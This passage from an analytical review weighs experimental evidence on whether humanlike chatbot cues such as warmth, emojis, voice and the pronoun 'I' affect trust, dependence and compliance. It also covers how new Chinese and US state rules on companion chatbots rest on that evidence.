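| Evaluation of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as stress and feeling supported | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

People rated the more skilful chatbots higher, but the estimated effect on use was only 0.11. Wording's effect on ratings was 0.45, well outside the interval for use. The "evaluation" category combines liking, satisfaction and stated trust. The 0.11 isn't an estimate of behaviour alone, because "use" includes the intention to use a chatbot again as well as behaviour such as how much people told it.

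The evidence on health outcomes is too thin to interpret. It comes from three experiments, and leaving one out changes the average to either 0.44 or zero, depending on which one. Many of the outcomes were intentions, such as planning to cook a recommended recipe. In an experiment on smoking that Qin and colleagues cite, a chatbot with several of these skills did not make people more motivated to quit, and they did not feel that it had more empathy.

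The effect on psychological outcomes could be a benefit in itself, since feeling less stressed is worthwhile even if the person's behavior doesn't change. Qin and colleagues found that this effect fell by 0.26 with each year of publication and suggest that the novelty may be wearing off. At that rate, the average effect would disappear in two years. All the experiments behind the trend date from after 2019, so it may reflect a few unusual results more than any change in users.

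The empathetic chatbots often gave practical help too. One suggested possible treatments, and another suggested ways to see a bad situation differently. Qin and colleagues also counted explaining a diagnosis as a communication skill. People have good reason to prefer a chatbot that explains itself, whether or not it seems human. Qin and colleagues judged only one of the 25 experiments to have a low risk of bias and 11 to have a high risk, which is another reason to treat the 0.45 as an upper estimate for warm wording.

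Newer work with large language models also links warmth to higher ratings of trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else thinks and feels) predicted trust, closeness and usefulness, among other things. Competence also predicted trust. One person can take part in many conversations, so 2,000 conversations may provide much less information than 2,000 people would. Here too, cheerful participants may have rated everything higher.

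Tone doesn't always have even this effect. PsyPost describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave its view on a moral dilemma. Its conversational style alone did little to change how much participants saw it as a moral agent, and the results suggested that no single conversational cue guarantees trust.

### Emojis

Researchers rarely test emojis on their own. Only two of the health studies that Qin and colleagues reviewed used emojis to express emotion. One also added empathetic phrases and humorous animations, and the other added emotional wording. Kumar's disclosure experiment mixed emojis with jokes and small talk, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country experiment varied them together with tone, so designers can't use any of these results to isolate the effect of emojis.

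*Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Jihye Lee and colleagues that comes closer. The researchers showed 394 American and 401 Chinese participants a conversation between a person and ChatGPT about anxiety or depression. ChatGPT's replies either contained emojis or were plain text. Americans rated the information worse when the replies contained emojis. If the person in the conversation had shared painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the service themselves. The Chinese participants' ratings did not change.

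The clearest test of emojis found that they did harm, at least among Americans and on a serious subject. A smiling face next to advice about depression can seem flippant, but it might do no harm in a chat about shoes. Participants read someone else's conversation, and the experiment measured their opinions rather than their behaviour. ChatGPT produced the versions with and without emojis, so the wording may also have differed slightly.

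The evidence for a cultural divide is weaker than Petrova's headline suggests. Chinese participants often gave the highest possible rating, so small increases from emojis may not have shown up. Cultural differences in how people read such details are still plausible. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of humanlike design in language models, gives the example of "maybe", which Americans take as polite and Koreans as evasive.

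Conversation length affected Americans' ratings more consistently than emojis did. Americans gave higher ratings on every measure when the person in the conversation asked follow-up questions and ChatGPT answered them. A longer conversation contains more advice, so this may be another case of people responding to help rather than to a social cue.

Many emojis don't resemble a person. An aeroplane emoji beside a flight time makes a message easier to scan, and any benefit from it is unrelated to humanlikeness. To isolate the effect of humanlikeness, the insurer could have Nora write "Lisbon in May, lovely choice!" with a smiling face, an aeroplane or no emoji, and compare how many customers buy the policy.

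### Speaking and saying "I"

A voice is a much stronger humanlike cue than an emoji. Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020) found in *The Human Takes It All* that listeners rated synthetic voices as more likable and less eerie the more human they sounded. This result doesn't show whether people believe what the voice tells them.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), by Michelle Cohn and colleagues, tested this with 2,165 Americans. Each participant asked a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The answers were otherwise identical, so this is one of the best-controlled tests of a humanlike cue in a chatbot.

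| What participants rated | Effect of adding a voice | Overall effect of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | Higher (d ≈ 0.17) | Not significant |
| Accuracy of the answers | Slightly higher (d ≈ 0.1) | Not significant |
| Trustworthiness of the system | Not significant | Not significant |
| Risk of relying on the answers | Not significant | Not significant |
| Whether they would check the answers elsewhere | Not significant | Not significant |

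Adding a voice made the answers seem slightly more accurate. For a typical participant, the chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" rose from about 33% to 38%. The voice did not make people rate the system as more trustworthy overall or say that they would check its answers less. Participants had no opportunity to check the answers, so the last result reflects only what they said they would do.

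The reported p-values for accuracy are too small. The analysis gives a standard error of 0.004 for the effect of the voice, but it can't be below about 0.034, given the number of participants (2,165) and how much they differed from one another. The analyses of risk and checking, which used the same participants, have standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. With a realistic standard error, the effect of the voice is still significant (p ≈ 0.006), but the evidence for it is much weaker than reported.

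The word "I" made no overall difference to any rating. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier, but these effects roughly cancel out. With realistic standard errors, the effects on accuracy are borderline significant. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" might make the system sound like an expert on medicines but make its career advice sound like mere opinion. They call the first idea speculative, and the pattern would have been hard to predict. Participants may also have ignored the word, since it appeared only in an opening phrase that they saw 20 times.

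Later papers have oversimplified these mixed results. Neither the voice nor the pronoun had any overall effect on perceived risk, but *Humanizing Machines* cites the experiment, along with two other papers, for the claim that "I" and emotional language make answers seem more credible and less risky. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* describes it as showing "a clear effect of anthropomorphism on risk perception". The experiment's own discussion section encourages this misreading by stating that people find information more accurate and less risky when it comes with humanlike cues.

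The experiment also shows that perceived humanlikeness and trust can be correlated even when the cue doesn't affect trust. People who rated the system as more humanlike also rated it as far more trustworthy, but the voice raised only the humanlikeness ratings. Some correlation was almost guaranteed because the humanlikeness questionnaire included an item on competence. The financial-advice experiment produced the same pattern.

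*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results for voice and pronoun in data from 1,530 Americans. Speech raised perceived humanlikeness and accuracy, and "I" had no general effect. The youngest adults trusted the system less than older generations did, but the cues affected every generation alike. Some or all of the participants may be the same people as in the earlier study, so this may not be an independent replication. The design is the same, and the age limit of 26 for Generation Z, which usually starts with people born in 1997, suggests that the data date from about 2023.

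Adding speech to text may affect people for reasons other than humanlikeness. Someone who hears an answer while reading it takes it in twice and may pay more attention. Comparing a humanlike voice with a robotic one would avoid this problem, since both groups would hear speech. *What's the Difference?* made this comparison in a symptom-checking experiment and found a difference in stated trust but not in confirmation bias.

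There is less evidence on behaviour. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested more money in a system when it spoke with a standard southern British accent than with a Liverpool or Birmingham one, but only if the system was giving them good returns. Investing money is real trust behaviour, and the finding suggests that a pleasing voice can't make up for bad results. All the voices were synthetic versions of human accents, so the experiment doesn't show what a humanlike voice adds. The strongest behavioural evidence remains the freight company's calls to truck drivers.

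### Four weeks with a voice

All these experiments measured reactions to a single session or a short series of questions. The main evidence on longer use is a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants had to use their assigned version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) for at least five minutes a day.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the two voices differed in their instructions as well as their sound. The engaging version was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express its feelings and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral version was to be formal and efficient, keep its emotions in check and answer concisely. Any difference in their effects could therefore come from tone of voice, word choice or reply length.

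People used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. These figures measure behaviour, and they fit what people who worry about humanlike AI would expect. But speaking and listening usually take longer than reading, which could explain the gap between text and voice. That doesn't explain the 36-second gap between the two voices, but a chatbot that gives concise answers will have shorter conversations however it sounds.

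The results for emotional dependence were the opposite. Fang and colleagues measured it by asking how much people needed the chatbot and how distressed they felt without it. On a scale from 1 to 5, dependence after four weeks was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. People who used a voice also reported less loneliness and less compulsive use. All these differences are small; the 0.11-point difference is equivalent to a d of about 0.15.

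These comparisons adjust for how long people used the chatbot each day, which can make voice look better than it is. Heavier users were more dependent in every group. Six minutes a day was heavy use in the text group but average in the engaging-voice group, so matching people by minutes compares heavy text users with average voice users. The adjustment also leaves out any harm that a voice does by making people talk for longer.

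Based on the published figures, this could matter a lot. Dependence rose by 0.10 with daily use. If that is per minute, the engaging voice's 1.8 extra minutes would add about 0.18 points, more than enough to cancel its advantage of 0.11. Comparing the three randomised groups without the adjustment would better test whether an engaging voice makes people more dependent.

Fang and colleagues also report that the advantages of voice disappeared among the heaviest users. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. This doesn't show that long conversations with a voice cause harm, because participants chose how much to talk beyond the required five minutes, and lonely people may have talked for longer. A trial could test whether longer conversations cause harm by randomly assigning people to five or thirty minutes a day, as well as to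 voice or text.

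## A ten-country experiment with a chatbot

Few of the experiments on wording, emojis and voices gave participants a reason to act on their trust. In December 2025, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reported a project in which people chatted with a modern chatbot and then decided how much real money to entrust to it. The project is the best direct test so far of whether humanlike cues make people trust a chatbot.

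The project began with 1,100 people in ten countries, who talked to a single version of a chatbot and described it. The researchers used these descriptions to design more and less humanlike versions, which they tested in an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil.

### What people notice

Participants in the ten-country survey spent four to five minutes talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was an AI, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to have a body or emotions. Afterwards, participants wrote down what had made it feel human or not, and rated it on ten traits.

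Participants mostly mentioned the conversation itself, such as how well it flowed, how fast the replies came and whether the chatbot understood their point of view. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the usual anthropomorphism questionnaires, developed largely for robots and older technology, concentrate on things chatbot users rarely think about.

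That is useful for designers, but it doesn't show that users never attribute a mind to a chatbot. The researchers asked for something specific about the system, and people can point to a fast reply much more easily than to a mind. The percentages are also rough, because Google's Gemini model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and the two people who labelled a sample of 100 for comparison agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

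### Four versions of one chatbot

The researchers gave GPT-4o four sets of instructions that varied two groups of cues separately. "Design characteristics" included a name, emojis, a delay before replies and an informal tone, while "conversational sociability" covered warmth and empathy. Each participant got a version with both groups of cues, only one or neither. About 600 people got each version, 100 of them in each country.

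The design cues alone raised ratings of "humanlike" by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Warmth and empathy alone raised them by 0.18, and all the cues together by 0.39. The separate effects add up to the combined one, so there is no sign that the cues depend on each other. Chen and colleagues had suggested in their disclosure experiment that cues work best when they match. This much larger experiment does not support that idea, though it could have missed an interaction of up to about 0.2 points.

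### The trust game

The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the standard trust game in 1995. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' version, a participant starts with 100 points, worth $2.50 in total, and sends any number of them to the chatbot. The experimenter triples the points on the way, and the chatbot then decides how many to return. Someone who sends x points and gets y back finishes with

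100 − x + y

For example, someone who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. If it returns 60, the participant ends up with 120 points, or $3. If it returns nothing, the participant ends up with 60. Participants gain by sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, so the amount sent measures trust behaviour.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (p = 0.97; d = 0.002, calculated from the published test statistic). The full set of cues also did not significantly raise stated trust across the whole sample.

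The trust game is an imprecise measure of trust, however. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), a review of this widely used game, is largely about its difficulties and limits. People send money for reasons other than trust, such as generosity or a taste for gambling. In *The determinants of trust*, which used large samples from six OECD countries, the return people expected explained only a small part of how much they sent. Random assignment spreads generous people and gamblers evenly across the versions, so they don't bias the comparison. But a cue could make people somewhat more hopeful of a fair return and hardly change what they send.

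The instructions may have further weakened any effect. The researchers told participants that the AI, like them, was motivated to maximise points. A partner that maximises only its own points returns nothing, so anyone who took this literally had no reason to send money to either version.

The game also measures only one kind of trust. Someone can believe everything a chatbot says about medicines and still expect it to keep the money, so the game tests the worry about bad advice only indirectly.

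Still, *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people send depends significantly on whether their partner is simulated. The null result is therefore unlikely to be due to a measure that is insensitive to what people know about their partner.

### How close to zero?

This null result is informative because the sample was large. With 600 people per version, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

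1.96 × √(2 / 600) ≈ 0.11

So the data are compatible with true effects from about −0.11 to 0.12. If the amounts people sent had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is an assumption, the upper limit would be about 3.5 points, or 9 cents out of $2.50. The pooled estimates for robots and stated trust are all well above this range.

An equivalence test uses the interval to decide whether the effect lies within chosen bounds. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a version made up of two one-sided tests. With bounds of d = −0.20 and d = 0.20, one test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were 0.20 or more, and the other checks whether they would be surprising if it were −0.20 or less. Both tests must be significant to conclude that the effect lies between the bounds.

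*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives a simpler rule that leads to the same decision. Two results are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside the bounds. The interval is 90% because each of the tests allows a 5% error at its own end. For the trust game, it runs from about −0.09 to 0.10, so the amounts sent to the two versions were equivalent within 0.20.

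Someone else could reasonably choose a different bound. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule and researchers should justify their choice by what depends on it. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, used 0.10 because the researchers found no earlier evidence to base a bound on. A company with a hundred million users might care about an effect of 0.05.

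The trust result also passes the test at 0.10, but with 600 people per group this would happen only about 7% of the time even if the true effect were exactly zero, because the estimate has to fall within 0.005 of zero. Lakens calculates that a test with such narrow bounds needs 1,713 people per group for 80% power. The 95% interval is a safer guide. It makes effects above about 0.12 unlikely but does not rule out smaller ones.

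### A small change in humanlikeness

A null result on trust means less if the cues hardly changed how human the chatbot seemed. They raised its humanlikeness rating by 0.39 points, or only about 0.32 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of humanlikeness raises trust behaviour by 0.3 standard deviations, the cues should have raised the amount sent by about 0.10 standard deviations (0.32 × 0.3). The experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and its results can't quite exclude one.

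Correlations from other chatbot studies suggest a stronger link between perceived humanlikeness and trust. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between perceived humanlikeness and affective trust (trust based on feelings). In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, the correlation with trust in the chatbot's goodwill was 0.59. The table shows the results the trust game should have produced if links of various strengths were entirely causal.

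| Assumed link from humanlikeness to money sent | Predicted effect (d) | Compared with the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (two links of 0.3, with stated trust in between) | 0.03 | Well inside |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | Just inside |
| 0.41 | 0.13 | Just outside |
| 0.59 | 0.19 | Well outside |

So the experiment is good evidence that humanlikeness does not affect people's use of money as strongly as it correlates with their questionnaire answers. It barely tests the more realistic claim in the top row, because testing that claim would take about 19,000 people per version.

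Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found a correlation between humanlikeness and trust in their own data too, and acknowledge that it may not be causal. Humanlikeness also predicts trust only loosely. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, trust varied widely among people who rated the chatbot similarly humanlike.

The cues probably had a modest effect on ratings because all four versions ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default. Even the least humanlike version could hold a fluent conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this a stringent test, and it is the right one for a company deciding whether to add a name and some emojis to a working chatbot. But the experiment can't show how much trust people place in fluent conversation itself, because every version offered it.

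Researchers can create much larger contrasts. In *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, humanlikeness averaged 2.48 in the least humanlike condition and 5.71 in the most humanlike, a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations. With a gap that wide, a link of 0.3 would produce an effect of about 1.1, which even a small study could detect. But a chatbot mechanical enough to create such a gap may also seem less useful, which would give people a sensible reason to trust it less.

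Schimmelpfennig and colleagues explain their null result differently. They argue that people trust a machine when they think it is competent and shares their goals. In their experiment, the cues did not significantly change ratings of competence. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that a robot's performance matters more for trust than its appearance. But the experiment did not vary competence, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

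Smaller experiments have also often failed to show that humanlike features affect trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, describes their results as mixed, with several finding either no significant effect or an effect only under certain conditions. In one experiment, a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance made no difference to trusting behaviour. The studies averaged 197 participants. A two-group comparison of that size has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.28 standard deviations, which is too wide to settle whether humanlike features affect trust.

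### Longer conversations

People wrote more to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25, interval about 0.14 to 0.37). This result was exploratory, though chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large.

The cause is less clear. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report the number of messages people sent, but their explanation concerns message length. They argue that people wrote more because the chatbot did, and that each side's messages then prompted the other to continue. If they are right, humanlikeness may have had little effect, since a wordy chatbot with no name or emojis might also draw longer answers. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the length of the chatbot's replies separately from its humanlike cues.

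The result doesn't show that people disclosed more, because the chats were about harmless subjects. But it gives companies a commercial reason to add humanlike cues even if trust stays the same. Another reason is that 80% of participants in the ten-country survey said they would like a more humanlike system than the one they had just used.

### How far to rely on the result

The experiment was not preregistered. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had registered the target sample size for the ten-country survey, and they describe their rules for excluding inattentive participants as preregistered too. For the experiment, they wrote a document with the sample size and analysis plan, but because of an upload problem they did not register it before the study began. They noticed only after collecting the data. They say they followed the plan and labelled any departures from it as exploratory, but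 readers cannot verify this.

This matters less for the trust game than for the other results. The game has one obvious outcome (the amount sent) and one obvious comparison (between the most and least humanlike versions). Researchers who search through their data are usually looking for an effect, and the researchers in this study reported none for the trust game.

However, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues have Google affiliations, and Google benefits from a null result because it makes humanlike chatbots look harmless. The missing registration removes a useful safeguard. They have shared their data and code, including conversations with excluded participants, so others can check whether the exclusions affected the result. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet.

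The conversations were also low-stakes. Nobody asked about a diagnosis or a debt, and nobody was in distress. People who are frightened or lonely may respond more strongly to warmth, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say the result may not apply to medical or financial advice. One short session also can't show what happens over months of use. The experiment used only text, so it didn't test whether a voice would have a stronger effect.

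Another limitation is that the experiment used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best chatbots. These hold longer and more convincing conversations, which already seem so human that adding a name and emojis might make even less difference, but nobody has repeated the trust game with a current model.

### Brazil and Japan

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mainly emphasize differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design raised stated trust and engagement, and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with the design cues but not the added warmth lowered stated trust, and made people less willing to use the chatbot again and less likely to see it as a friend. The researchers conclude that the risk depends on how humanlike design interacts with culture, and that regulation should take this into account.

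These results are exploratory. With 100 people per version in each country, the experiment had 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.40 or larger. An estimate had to exceed about 0.28 to reach significance, so any significant effect in a single country is probably an overestimate. A null result in a single country is also weak evidence that there was no effect, because by Lakens's calculation, an equivalence test with 100 people per group has 80% power only if the bounds are at least as wide as ±0.41.

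With nine measures of trust and engagement, six countries, and three versions to compare with the plainest one, the experiment also allowed 162 comparisons. If the cues had no effect, about eight of these would still be significant by chance. The Brazilian results all point the same way, but that could also be chance, because a few unusually enthusiastic people in one group could raise several measures at once.

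Researchers have to test the difference between countries directly, because a significant effect in Brazil and a non-significant one elsewhere would not show that the countries differ. With these samples, the difference would have to be about 0.56 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effects in Brazil and Japan could differ by that much if they really run in opposite directions, and they would then partly cancel out in the pooled average. The interval from −0.11 to 0.12 therefore limits the average effect across the six countries, but one country could still have a larger effect.

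In the ten-country survey, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot as more humanlike than those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. This may reflect culture, but people in some countries also give higher ratings to almost everything, and GPT-4o may write more naturally in some languages than in others. The experiment largely avoids these problems because it compares people within the same country, and the cues raised humanlikeness ratings in every country.

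Other research gives no clear reason to expect a negative effect in Japan. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption, found that anthropomorphism influences trust more in Eastern cultures and less in more individualistic countries. Both patterns suggest that Japanese users would respond more positively than Americans. But research on technology adoption relies heavily on correlations between questionnaire answers, so this finding is no more reliable for prediction than the exploratory one it contradicts.

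*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how people in Japan and the United States behave towards machines in general. It compares 600 people in Japan, who took part in a preregistered study, with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Some of them played a simpler trust game, in which the first player either takes a small, safe payment or lets the second player decide the outcome. When the second player was an AI, 79% of Japanese and 78% of American participants let it decide.

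The two countries differed when the AI had gone first and taken the risk. In Japan, 56% of participants then shared the gains with it, compared with 34% in the United States, where most kept the larger payment. Americans who exploited the AI also reported much less guilt. Karpus and colleagues did not vary any humanlike cues, so they can't show whether such cues work differently in the two countries. Their results do suggest that Japanese and American participants differ more in how fairly they treat a machine than in how much they trust it. However, only about 100 people per country decided whether to trust the AI, so the study could easily have missed a real ten-percentage-point gap in trust.

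## What a risk argument can take from these numbers

*The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (Peter, Riemer and West, 2025) is a prominent recent warning about humanlike AI. It cites research in which large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, write more persuasively and with more apparent empathy than many people, and infer users' traits from what they type. According to the University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), Peter, Riemer and West coined the term "anthropomorphic seduction" for the allure of these qualities.

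*Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025) explains to general readers how humanlike chatbots could lead to harm. People trust chatbots enough to reveal very personal information. Chatbots are also highly persuasive, so the companies that run them could manipulate people on a large scale, for example by having a trusted companion chatbot casually recommend a product.

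Most of this argument doesn't depend on faces, names or emojis. Peter and colleagues are mainly concerned with fluent, empathetic conversation. Every version of the chatbot in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game could offer that, so the game's null result doesn't refute their concern. But it counts against the idea that making a fluent chatbot seem a little more human makes people trust it much more. It is also uncertain whether trust leads to disclosure, because people may describe an illness simply to get a useful answer, or because the chatbot asked.

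One of their proposed remedies depends more on humanlikeness. They suggest testing chatbots for "human likeness", making companies publish the result as a rating, and letting legislators set acceptable levels for different contexts and age groups. This would help only if more humanlike chatbots did more harm. In the trust game, the cues raised ratings of humanlikeness but not the amount of money people sent, so a humanlikeness rating could be a poor guide to harm. A rating based on how often users follow a chatbot's wrong advice would measure harm more directly.

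Other arguments start from emotion. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues warn in *All Too Human?*, a Google DeepMind paper, that users may form emotional connections with humanlike AI and rely on it too much, at the expense of their privacy and autonomy. They add that the effects of humanlike AI are often benign. *Tool or Companion?* similarly argues that warmth and personality lead people to anthropomorphise chatbots and then to rely on them emotionally. The evidence for the first step, anthropomorphism, is good. Testing the second, emotional reliance, requires studies of attachment over months rather than a single round of a money game.

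### Rules that assume an effect

China's rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a person's personality and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. A law firm's analysis, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), describes the rules as the first to treat "anthropomorphic inducement" as the core risk.

China's rules on anthropomorphic AI services address dependence, compliance and disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that providers may not induce emotional dependency, use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm them, or offer virtual partners or family members to minors. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026)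 adds that chatbots may not generate content that solicits personal information.

About a dozen US states passed laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's first such law had taken effect on 1 January. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". This definition determines which chatbots the law covers, but does not ban the features. On 10 September, Governor Newsom signed a second law that keeps the definition and adds duties for chatbots that children can use (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The second law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties start that July.

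New York's law regulates the cues themselves. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that chatbots may not use with minors, including suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, presenting outputs as its personal opinions, and flattery. When the bill was new, the New York State Senate website described the targeted features as ways for chatbots to stimulate emotional connections with minors.

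The version of the bill that the New York State Senate printed in January 2026 would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I", "my" or "me" when talking to minors. Legislators removed this ban, and the available evidence gives little reason to regret the removal. In one experiment, a chatbot's use of "I" had no overall effect on how American adults rated its answers, but the experiment didn't include children. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in an Associated Press story, republished by ABC News, that several of the remaining categories are so broad that banned behaviour is hard to tell from ordinary responsiveness.

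Each argument or rule depends on a different chain of effects, so each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Argument or rule | What has to be true | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Peter and colleagues | Humanlike conversation creates trust, and trust leads to disclosure and makes people easier to manipulate | True personal facts revealed, advice followed |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Humanlike design creates emotional connection, which leads to over-reliance | Wrong advice followed after weeks of use |
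| *Tool or Companion?* | Warmth increases anthropomorphism, which leads to emotional reliance | Dependence over months |
| China's rules | Emotional interaction can cause dependency and harmful decisions | Dependence, decisions against the user's interest |
| New York's law | Claimed emotions and opinions make minors attached | Minors' attachment and what they do because of it |

All three jurisdictions exempt customer service chatbots, though New York does so only if the chatbot can't discuss other topics. A version of Nora that could discuss only insurance would probably be exempt in all three. The main field experiments on cues and compliance used business chatbots that bought clothes or offered loads to truck drivers, but the laws mostly cover companion chatbots, for which there is much less evidence on individual cues. Legislators can reasonably protect children before the evidence is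 complete, but neither they nor their critics can treat the trust game or the freight calls as a test of how companion chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

### Choosing an estimate

Someone who wants to put a number on one of these risks can do it in four steps.

1. Choose the outcome that matches the harm. If the worry is bad advice, use the share of people who follow it. Ratings of warmth or humanlikeness don't measure any of the harms in the table.
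2. Prefer behavioural results from large, preregistered experiments. If there are none for the relevant outcome, admit the gap instead of borrowing a number from a different outcome.
3. Discount pooled averages, because they usually overstate what a large new study would find.
4. Use a range of effects. Include zero unless large independent replications have ruled it out.

The third step can use the two rough rules already applied to the robot studies. The first divides the pooled estimate by three, and the second multiplies it by 0.80 and subtracts 0.18. The pooled effect of humanlike cues in text chatbots is 0.36, which becomes 0.12 under the first rule and 0.11 under the second. The pooled effect combines ratings with behaviour, so the effect on behaviour alone is probably smaller still.

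The two rules give conflicting results when the pooled estimate is small. Skilful wording raised the use of health chatbots by 0.11, an estimate that becomes 0.04 under the first rule and −0.09 under the second. The negative figure suggests only that the effect may be zero, and isn't evidence that skilful wording drives people away.

For a typical request from a text chatbot to an adult who knows it is a machine, a reasonable range for the effect of humanlike cues is −0.1 to 0.2, though this is a judgement and not a confidence interval. The lower end comes from the trust game, whose interval runs from −0.11 to 0.12. The upper end is above that interval because experiments on compliance have had more positive results than the trust game. For a voice system that phones people, the upper end should be at least 0.3, which is about the effect of humanlike speech on truck drivers' stated interest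 in a load.

### From d to percentages

Most readers can't tell from d how many more people would do what a chatbot asks. Multiplying d by about 1.81 converts it to a change in the log odds of complying. This assumes that people differ in how inclined they are to comply, that each person complies once this inclination passes a certain point, and that the inclinations follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve. The multiplier is the standard deviation of that distribution in units of log odds, π/√3.

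Suppose that 30% of the insurer's customers fill in the feedback form when the version with the gear icon asks, and that Nora's humanlike cues have an effect of d = 0.1:

log odds = ln(0.30 / 0.70) + 1.81 × 0.1 = −0.85 + 0.18 = −0.67

share who comply = 1 / (1 + e^0.67) = 0.34

So 34% of customers would fill in the form for Nora. The table gives the results for other effects.

| True effect (d) | Share who comply | Change per million requests |
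|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 26% | 37,000 fewer |
| 0 | 30% | None |
| 0.1 | 34% | 39,000 more |
| 0.2 | 38% | 81,000 more |
| 0.5 | 51% | 215,000 more |

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If only 2% of people would normally comply, an effect of 0.1 raises this to 2.4%, which is about 4,000 more people per million. Few people would agree to hand over their savings, so the lower baseline is more realistic for many serious harms. Applying the four-point gain from a feedback form to fraud would overstate the effect about tenfold.

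### A million requests

An effect of d = 0.1 is too small for most laboratory experiments to detect, but it would still produce 39,000 extra acts of compliance per million requests. That would matter a great deal if each one did harm, so a small d is not enough reason to dismiss a risk.

However, multiplying by the number of users can't show that an effect exists. If the true effect is zero, a billion requests produce no extra compliance. The uncertainty also doesn't average out over many requests, because the same unknown average effect applies to all of them. With a range of −0.1 to 0.2 for that effect, a million requests could produce between 37,000 fewer acts of compliance and 81,000 more.

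It is still reasonable to act on a possible effect. Someone who thinks that d = 0.1 and d = 0 are equally likely should expect about 20,000 extra acts per million requests, which may justify a precaution that takes little effort. But those probabilities have to come from evidence about the cue, not from the number of users. The calculation should also include the chance that the cue reduces compliance, and cases where compliance is good, such as taking a prescribed medicine.

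Suppose someone has a 1% chance of agreeing to any one harmful request from a chatbot, and a cue with d = 0.1 raises this to 1.2%. Over 100 requests, if each decision is independent, the chance of agreeing at least once rises from 63% to 70%. Most of the danger comes from the number of requests rather than the cue. Long use would make the cue itself much more dangerous only if the cue's effect grew as the person became attached to the chatbot.

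### Reasons the effects could be larger

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. Nearly all the experiments on cues ended within about an hour, so a cue that had no effect in them might still have one after many conversations.

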